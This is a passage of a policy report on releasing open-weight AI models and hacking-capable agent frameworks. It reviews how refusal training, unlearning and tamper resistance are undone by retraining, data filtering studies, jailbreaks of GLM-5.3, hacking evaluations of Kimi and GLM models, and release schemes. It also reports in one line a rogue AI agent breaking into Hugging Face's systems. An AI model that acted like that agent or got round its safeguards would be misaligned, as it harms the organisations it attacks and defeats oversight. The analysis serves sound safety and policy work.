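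Loss of privacy is probably the largest drawback. A security tester's requests reveal which organisations are being tested and where their defences are weak. A server that collects this information from hundreds of testers would be an attractive target for thieves. The component is also useless on networks with no internet connection, which include some of the industrial sites that most need testing. Other researchers cannot inspect it or correct its errors, and if the maintainer runs out of money, all users lose it at once. Many people choose self-hosted software to avoid these problems.

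Open-source projects tend to leave control with the user, as Pentest-AI does. Some of its checks rely on an outside server that waits for a signal from the target, and whoever runs that server can see details of the contact. The tool therefore lets users run their own server instead or turn the function off. That is the right choice for privacy, but it means the project could never use the server to restrict what the tool is used for.

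### Rebuilding what the maintainer withholds

Even a component that nobody can download may not stay exclusive for long. In October 2026 several outlets reported that AI agents were rebuilding the source code of commercial software from the finished programs, a task called *decompilation*. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* mentions the games GoldenEye and Halo, the image editor Photoshop and the mainframe software of banks. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported for 404 Media that a hobbyist site was closing because AI had made this once very difficult work trivial. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) adds that the site complained that AI had "broken the community aspect" and that bad actors were abusing openly published work.

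Test results also support this. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for a benchmark built from private programs. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges at the first try, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9%. When each model had up to four tries, the newer one reached 99.2% and the older one 68.7%. Both models are hosted, so their provider could refuse to rebuild an attack tool. The figures don't show how well an open-weight model would do.

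Rebuilding a large program still takes substantial resources. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes three months of work with several helpers to rebuild one shooter. The models processed more than 500 billion tokens (fragments of text); 500 billion would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of ten cents per million. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that 83% of its functions match the original byte for byte. A component of a testing agent would be a tiny fraction of the game's size.

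All these projects started from a finished program on the developer's own computer. Shipping the sensitive component in compiled form, without its source code, might therefore keep it secret for only days or weeks once a capable person wants to read it. Keeping the component on a server is safer because outsiders have no file to take apart. They can see only its inputs and outputs, and only if they have an account or know someone who does.

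But an attacker doesn't need an exact copy. TechSpot attributes the recent speed partly to the AI having the original program to check its work against. An AI agent can check attack software by trying it on a test machine, so it could write a replacement by trial and error without seeing the original. The published half of the tool would help, because it shows what requests the missing part has to answer.

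How long a server-held component stays exclusive depends on what it contains. Ordinary code would probably stay exclusive for a few months at most, though nobody has tested this. A component whose value lies in information that outsiders cannot infer, such as details of unpublished flaws, could stay exclusive until that information comes out. Even a short delay can help when the component exploits a newly announced flaw. Most owners of the exposed Citrix systems secured them within about a week, so attackers who got a tool a week later would have had far fewer targets.

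## Can a published model carry its own safeguards?

Safeguards built into an open-weight model restrain people who use it unmodified, but retraining can remove most of these safeguards. The most durable method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This has worked in tests for specialised biology, but the one large attempt to apply it to hacking achieved little, and it is almost useless against propaganda.

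A published model's own safeguards have to be in its weights because a user who hosts the model can remove everything else, including filters and the restrictions in an agent framework. Safeguards trained into the weights come with every copy and work in any framework, but further training changes those same weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make retraining too laborious for most people.

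### Four kinds of safeguard

A language model gains most of its knowledge during *pretraining*, when it learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. Later training on smaller, chosen sets of examples mainly shapes how the model uses that knowledge.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | What changes in the model | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After pretraining, trains the model to decline dangerous requests | How it responds | All of the dangerous knowledge |
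| Unlearning | After pretraining, trains the model to fail on a chosen subject | Its access to the knowledge | Often enough for the knowledge to return |
| Tamper-resistant training | Simulates tampering and trains the model to withstand it | How easily later training can undo a safeguard | Often the knowledge as well |
| Data filtering | Removes hazardous documents before the model sees them | What it learns in the first place | Little of the knowledge |

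Refusal training is the easiest safeguard to undo, because the model can still do everything it has learned to decline. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI staff trained gpt-oss-120b further, its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0% while its general abilities held up. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that others have already altered to disable safeguards, so most people who want such a model don't need the skill to make one. The operators of CopyCop probably used one. Tse and colleagues warn that retraining on common, harmless datasets can also erode refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may lose some of the safeguards without noticing.

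Unlearning goes deeper than refusal training. One leading method, *circuit breaking*, leaves the model's internal activity alone on harmless text but pushes it far from its usual pattern on dangerous text, so that the model can no longer use what it knows. The effect still tends to be shallow. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone the best refusal and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps, each a small update to the weights based on a handful of examples.

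Tamper-resistant training should do better, and its inventors often report that their models withstand tampering with thousands of examples or more. In other researchers' tests, however, the best result is only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One likely reason is that each method prepares the model for a narrow range of tampering, and outsiders try other kinds. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so a developer whose rivals publish undamaged models has reason to avoid them.

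### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to tamper with if it never learned the dangerous subject. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the whole collection, and for others they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a biological weapon.

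Examining every document closely would have taken too many resources, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. A simple program checked each document against a list of technical terms and cleared more than 90% of them. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they were actually about the hazardous subjects. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing power as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

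The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the hazardous subjects, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the subject missing from their training data. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking, one of those later safeguards, but made no difference to the filtered models. This is an advantage because most people who retrain a model have harmless reasons and would not know they had removed a safeguard.

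Ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, though, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands more. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used for retraining covers fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, and it cost over $200,000 to make, including its accompanying tests. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear whether a shortage of material would hold anyone back for long.

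The 10,000 steps are consistent with the figure of several hundred, which comes from outsiders' tests of safeguards added after pretraining. But the people who built the filtered models also did the tampering, and they expect other forms of tampering to extract more from the models. The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and they answered only multiple-choice questions. The result may not carry over to a model hundreds of times larger.

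OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It screened out hazardous biosecurity text with filters from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well on biology. This comparison tests only the halving, though Casper and colleagues count it as a case of ineffective filtering. A model trained on half as much text about a subject can still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of the relevant text, even if that meant losing harmless documents. Filtering may have to be nearly complete to have any effect.

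### When a search tool supplies the answer

An agent can use information that its model doesn't remember. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on the hazardous subjects and, with each question, gave the models the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the summaries. Circuit breaking still prevented correct answers, so using both safeguards together makes sense. But no combination worked when the researchers retrained the model and also supplied the summary.

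Someone who hosts an agent can give it a folder of papers on the subject its developer filtered out of the training data. This is a serious objection to filtering as a safeguard for agents.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person with the same search tool could look up the answer too. That is fair when the answer sits in one document, but less convincing when the work lies in knowing what to look for and combining the results. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test with large ones. If it is true, filtering would make an agent slower and less reliable but would not stop it from helping. An agent can also run many bad searches at little expense, which would reduce the benefit of filtering.

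This weakness could even be useful in a hosted model, because the provider could keep a hazardous subject out of the weights and give only trusted customers access to a database about it. But when users host the model themselves, they decide what the database contains.

Filtering also helps only when the misuse requires specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that others had trained without toxic text and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, while tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply can emerge without any such documents. By that reasoning, filtering will not stop a model from writing political comments in the voice of a retired teacher. Identifying people from their posts also takes mostly ordinary reading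 and searching, although some open-weight models in Wen and Li's experiment identified people from memory. Removing personal information from the training data might make that harder, unless the model can search the web.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hacking problem

Casper and colleagues list hacking among the open questions for filtering because the harmful skills are so closely tied to the useful ones. A developer can leave out most of virology and still have a good coding assistant. But repairing a security flaw requires understanding what an intruder could do with it, and skills such as reading unfamiliar code help both attackers and defenders.

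The best evidence comes from Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's own account. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as its later training grew. It traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and in some of the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. It removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

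Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on all the data. In its internal test, the models had to produce working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

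The new training added 57.5 points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, most likely general practice at coding and long tasks, though the removal may also have missed some security material. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails with one flaw can often try another.

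This was a much weaker measure than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with far more post-training, so it started with whatever security knowledge K3 had. Filtering from the start of pretraining might do more, but it would require pretraining a model of about 3 trillion parameters again, and the result would probably be worse at defence. One of Moonshot's stated reasons for publishing the weights is to help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

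Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the published model on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent must carry out a long attack from start to finish. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did about as well on three new ranges as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, though neither completed the hardest range. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so it can monitor and block dangerous requests. Each successful attack by the Kimi model cost about $42, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

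Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so the testers did not need to trick or alter it. Moonshot had removed security data from two stages of training, so it is odd that the company then published a model with no effective refusals, at least in these tests. Refusals might at least have delayed an unskilled attacker, as a check built into an open-source tool might.

Moonshot also defends the release by saying the model still trails hosted models that have been public for at least three months. That lead looks small, because AISI found the model level with a hosted model that was about four months old when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

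### Testing for the worst case

Ordinary safety tests can make a capable model look harmless. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat the human expert baseline. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it against such deliberate retraining before release.

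Wallace and colleagues tried to find the most harm that could be done with the model by an attacker who had expert staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests. They trained another to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and material from experts, and a third to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. Their main comparison was with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. For biology, they also used the open-weight rivals DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

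The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The retrained version still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and roughly matched it on tests from the non-profit SecureBio. It generally scored slightly higher than the other open-weight models.

Training the model for hacking barely improved its performance. It had never refused the hacking tasks before this training, and it still performed worse than o3 afterward. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious danger, in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

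OpenAI was testing its own product and presumably hoped for a reassuring result. But the test was demanding in some ways, since few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's. The researchers also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. The test was less demanding in its agent software, because the researchers gave the model only basic tools. They acknowledge that a framework that splits the work among several agents might have raised the scores.

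The reassuring finding about hacking soon became outdated. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Developers of every kind of agent have worked to fix those faults. The importance of these general skills would also explain why Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking ability after the security data was removed.

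Less than a year after the gpt-oss release, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model completed a simulated attack on a network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June, and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards blocked none of this work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The simulated networks differ from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the improvement since gpt-oss is clearly large. In July, after testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted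 ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

OpenAI's findings still hold for gpt-oss, at least with the tools available at the time, but they don't show what open-weight models can do now. AISI's result for K3.1 Pro is not a worst case, because it came from the model as published, and retraining or better agent software might enable the model to do more.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of comparing each release with what is already available. If each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. Thinking Machines, another AI developer, explains its own release decisions in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It also considers a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities important but insufficient. Tse and colleagues propose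 that developers of open-weight models set their warning levels lower than providers do, because a provider can still add protection after release.

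## How should agent tools and models be released?

A developer whose model has dangerous abilities can reasonably let defenders use it first and publish the weights later. At present this gives defenders a head start of weeks or months, because another developer soon publishes a similar model. Rules for agent frameworks are harder to write, because what a framework can do depends on the model that drives it. A framework that looks harmless at release can become dangerous when someone else publishes a stronger model.

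### The dispute over openness

Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders check developers' claims. Tse and colleagues point out that testers who have the weights can attack a model with the same tools a real attacker would use, which makes the test more realistic than querying the model through a provider's interface. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time.

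Releasing model weights openly also helps defenders. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the model-sharing site Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. An organisation in that position has good reason to want a model that no provider can monitor or switch off.

Open release can also spread power more widely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. These are good reasons to protect small, specialised models, but the dispute is mostly about the largest ones, whose benefits reach fewer people. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues,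 2026) warns that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach for people without the data, computing power and expertise to use it. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls the hardware hurdle for Z.AI's newer model "brutal" and puts the minimum for running it at 217 GB.

The case for restraint is that nobody can recall a published model or monitor its use. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, records 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions.

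Most people in the dispute accept both sets of facts. They disagree mainly about how much harm one more open model adds.

### Marginal risk and its limits

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. The assessor names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is without open models, and examines how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was too thin to estimate the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't compare models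 systematically with existing tools.

The method is useful because it separates cases that people often treat as the same. A new model that writes political articles adds very little risk, since the operators of CopyCop already had one that was good enough, but a model that can find a way into a well-defended network adds much more if attackers had no such model before.

Small additions can still build up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Scores from the summer of 2026 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, give an example. Z.AI reports 24.4% for GLM-5.2 (the leading open-weight model at hacking in June), 32.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also measured Kimi K3 at 32%. A rule allowing any release that scored within ten points of the best open model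 would have stopped GLM-5.3, but it would have allowed Kimi K3 and could then have allowed a model at 42%, followed by one at 52%.

Developers could compare each release with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival. Comparing with a fixed date shows how much the whole series of releases has advanced, which helps governments and defenders decide what to prepare for. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because holding one back achieves little if an equally capable model is already public. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release, though they don't say how large a cumulative change would justify doing so.

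The choice of comparison model also matters. Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them would get lighter checks. This comparison is lenient for misuse because attackers can't freely use a closed model's full abilities. An open model that only equals a closed one may therefore still give them abilities they didn't have.

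### Older norms for dangerous releases

Security researchers had a similar argument long before language models. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published SATAN, a free program that checked networks for known weaknesses, and critics feared that it would help intruders break in. Its defenders replied that intruders already knew the weaknesses and that network owners needed to see them too. Free attack toolkits such as Metasploit later became standard equipment for professional testers.

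Researchers settled on a compromise for individual software flaws. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The wait is useful because it usually ends with a fix that owners can install.

In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in versions of increasing size, an approach called *staged release*. When it announced the model in February, it published only a version much smaller than the full 1.5 billion parameters because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, two recent graduates had already built and published their own copy of the full model.

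OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, but more probably the model was too weak to be worth misusing. The staged release gave researchers time to study the model, but unlike a security flaw, people's susceptibility to fake news had no fix to wait for.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI scheme

Tse and colleagues (November 2026) give the most detailed release rules for open-weight models. The rules cover only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best available models, and exempt smaller ones. A developer judges a planned release on four dimensions.

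*Deployment environment* means where people will use the model and under what oversight. If the weights are open, people can use the model almost anywhere, often with no oversight.

A *threat source* is who or what could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues sort the people into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and well-resourced actors comparable to the developer. Because altered versions spread from one group to the next, the developer can't assess each group separately.

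A model's *enabling capability* is what it can do that makes a particular harm possible. The developer has to estimate this for the most dangerous version of the model that a well-resourced attacker could produce, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues pay special attention to bottleneck abilities, the ones an attacker most needs and can't easily get elsewhere.

*Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Open release can raise it by giving defenders better tools. The other three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and a more resilient society can tolerate more of that danger.

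The result places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, restricts access to approved users, or offers the model only through a hosted service while deciding about the weights |
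| Red | The model crosses a line that the developer considers unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, the response falls to hosting platforms and others.

The scheme is a good checklist, but it won't settle many disagreements. It has no formula for combining the four dimensions and relies on a "holistic judgment", so two companies could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to apply. Tse and colleagues say that the same ability may be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a badly prepared one, but published weights are available in both. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places, such as a small town whose water controls still have a default password.

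Z.AI also helped write rules it would apply to its own products, and it may lose customers to competitors that publish first. The people who make the holistic judgement are therefore under commercial pressure.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to the model card, hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" later in training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

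Z.AI first gave selected security partners access to its model in controlled environments. It then widened access through its hosted service and published the weights on 28 August. Baptista and Chen report that the company had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. Z.AI could enforce this limit only on its own servers, because people who downloaded the weights could use them without verification.

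The refusals did come with the weights, but they were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the paper, has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.AI and restricts access to its own best hacking model. But the result fits what other researchers have found about refusals in open-weight models.

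Under the scheme, the developer is supposed to assess what an attacker could do after removing a model's safeguards, so two weeks of strengthening them should hardly have affected the decision. If GLM-5.3 belonged in the yellow zone on 14 August, it probably still belonged there on 28 August, when Z.AI gave it the full release meant for green models. The delay makes more sense as a head start for the security partners, but there seems to be no public figure for how many flaws they fixed in that time.

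Reactions were divided. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. His organisation wrote the scheme with Z.AI, so he is hardly neutral, but the delay still set a useful precedent. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills three days after the announcement.

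### Tiers that stay closed

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a stricter arrangement in which developers would open a model only as far as they can demonstrate that doing so is safe. Most models would remain freely available. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was still valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download its weights, much as the medical database UK Biobank admits only approved users. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights.

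The proposal differs from the Concordia AI and Z.AI scheme in two ways. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, so the judgement would depend less on the company that wants to publish. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world might never have access to them.

With verified downloads, a single dishonest or careless researcher can leak the weights to everyone. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. A sandbox is much safer because the weights never leave the developer's servers, but running one costs money and makes the developer a provider again. A sandbox also rules out some of the uses people most want open weights for, such as working offline or with confidential data.

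Both proposals also depend on what competitors do. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from May 2025. Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction and kept the weights closed. DeepSeek's update of R1 scored higher on general tests, and DeepSeek published it with few restrictions. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that general tests don't measure weapons knowledge. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing the two models' risks.

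### Applying the zones to an agent framework

Suppose two volunteers have written a free agent framework for testing company networks. It divides the work among several agents, records failed attempts and tries alternatives. They want to publish it responsibly in July 2026, so they use the four dimensions.

| Dimension | For a published model | For the volunteers' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Anywhere with enough hardware | Any ordinary computer, with a local or a hosted model |
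| Threat source | Retraining takes some skill | Anyone who can edit code, or ask a model to edit it |
| Enabling capability | Fixed in the weights, though retraining can raise it | Almost nothing alone, and possibly a great deal with a strong model |
| Societal resilience | Depends on how prepared defenders are | The same |

The third row is the most difficult case. Z.AI's model card gives results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-development tasks, for several models run in the same agent framework, Anthropic's Claude Code. Within two hours, Qwen3.8-Max completed 14 tasks, Kimi K3 completed 36 and GLM-5.3 completed 105. Part of the difference is speed, because the test adjusts the time limit for how fast each model writes. With six hours, Kimi K3 completed 70 and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

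If the volunteers' framework behaved similarly, a test with Kimi K3 in July might put it in the green zone. By the end of August, anyone could connect the unchanged framework to GLM-5.3 and complete almost three times as many tasks in two hours.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built a small hacking agent and gave it descriptions of 15 known security flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when it ran on GPT-4, but none when it ran on any other model they tried, including several open-weight ones. Someone who had tested the agent only with the open-weight models of early 2024 would have concluded that it was harmless.

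The scheme's rules for repeating tests don't cover this well. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after they make a material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tool use or form of release. But a framework also needs a new test when someone else publishes a better model, and by then the framework is already public. The volunteers can't test with models that don't exist yet, so their estimate of the worst case is partly a forecast.

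Rules written for model weights are also designed for a finished product with a release date. Many open-source projects are public from their first week, and contributors keep adding functions. Each change may be too minor to warrant a review, even if a year of changes turns a note-taking assistant into something that can run attacks. Volunteer contributors are unlikely to have money for outside audits.

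Withholding a framework achieves less than withholding a model, because a framework is far cheaper to rebuild. Training a leading model costs a fortune, while the agent that Fang and colleagues built had 91 lines of code. Withdrawing a framework after release may do slightly more good than withdrawing a model, though, because unmaintained code gradually stops working with new models and services, whereas an old model doesn't get worse.

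A sensible rule for frameworks would therefore depend less on the release date. Maintainers could test with the strongest open-weight and hosted models, publish which ones they used and when, and repeat the test when a clearly stronger model appears. They could also delay the parts that are hardest to replace or that attackers need most urgently, such as a function that exploits a newly disclosed flaw. Even a week's delay would have helped when HexStrike AI appeared alongside the Citrix flaws. A delay would not stop a skilled team, and honest testers would lose a week in which they could have checked their clients' systems.

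### What a delay buys

How much time a developer gains by keeping a model closed depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

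The average lag is somewhat longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, at the upper end of AISI's July estimate. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores even earlier with private models. Defenders could have a longer head start if those companies let them use the private models.

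Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives some idea of what defenders can do before a similarly dangerous model becomes public. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues say that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They consider GLM-5.3, which was public by the end of August, a comparable danger. The number of flaws is substantial for about four months' work, but finding flaws does not fix them, and the figure comes from Anthropic, which chose to restrict the model.

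Delaying the release of a model's weights gains the public time only until a rival releases an equally capable model. Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights 14 days after announcing the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 82 days after that announcement, so unless another model caught up sooner, Z.AI used about a sixth of the time available. Waiting several more weeks would have gained the public more time, but waiting a year would have gained little more than waiting three months.

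A delay also helps only with flaws that defenders can find before the delay ends. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers keep publishing new fixes, and a head start in August cannot stop attackers who have downloaded the model from using it on each one.

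Delaying the release of a new model does almost nothing to limit propaganda and surveillance, because existing open-weight models can already be used for both. Defenders also can't use the delay to prepare a fix, as they could for a software vulnerability.

### When researchers keep their code

Makers of attack-capable agent tools have mostly published them outright, as the developers of HexStrike AI, CyberStrikeAI and Strix did. Academic researchers have sometimes been more cautious. Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the agent's prompts from the public but offered them to people who asked.

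Withholding the prompts probably delayed imitators very little. The published paper explained the design and showed that it worked, which is much of what a competent programmer needs to copy it, and free security-testing agents were widely available by the following year. But withholding the prompts made the result harder to check. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected that attack code for many of the flaws was already online, so the agent might have found it there. Critics could have tested that explanation with access to the full agent.

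Lermen and colleagues also withheld their agent for identifying the people behind online accounts. Later in 2026, Wen and Li reported agents that did a similar job. Withholding the agent may still have prevented some harm, because a stalker who can't program might have benefited from a ready-made tool, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Researchers who withhold an agent's code can reduce the loss of scrutiny by giving it to a few independent reviewers before they publish the results. The reviewers could check whether the agent does what the paper describes, and the public would get the warning without the tool. This would work best when the method is hard to guess. If the agent is 91 lines of code, the announcement that it works may help an imitator more than the code would.

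## Which companies and platforms can still refuse service?

An operator who hosts their own agent still depends on other companies for the software and the model, and often for a rented machine. Any of these companies can refuse service, but most lose their influence once the operator has downloaded a copy. The companies' rules also mainly target other problems, such as malware that infects their users.

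| What the operator needs | Who can refuse | What the operator can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code | Code repository or package registry | Find a fork or an older copy |
| A model | Model hub, or a provider if the agent calls a hosted model | Use another hub, another host or a saved copy |
| Extra abilities | Skill marketplace | Write the skill, or have a model write it |
| A machine | Cloud company | Rent elsewhere or use a home computer |
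| Contact with the outside world | Chat services, social networks and other websites | Open new accounts or pass the agent off as a person |

### Code repositories and package registries

GitHub forbids using its site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware or controlling infected machines. It allows dual-use security research, including working attack code, and assumes that people who post it mean well. If abuse becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict a project, usually by requiring a login, to disrupt an attack that uses GitHub to distribute the code. It removes content only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where it can, and doesn't try to purge other copies.

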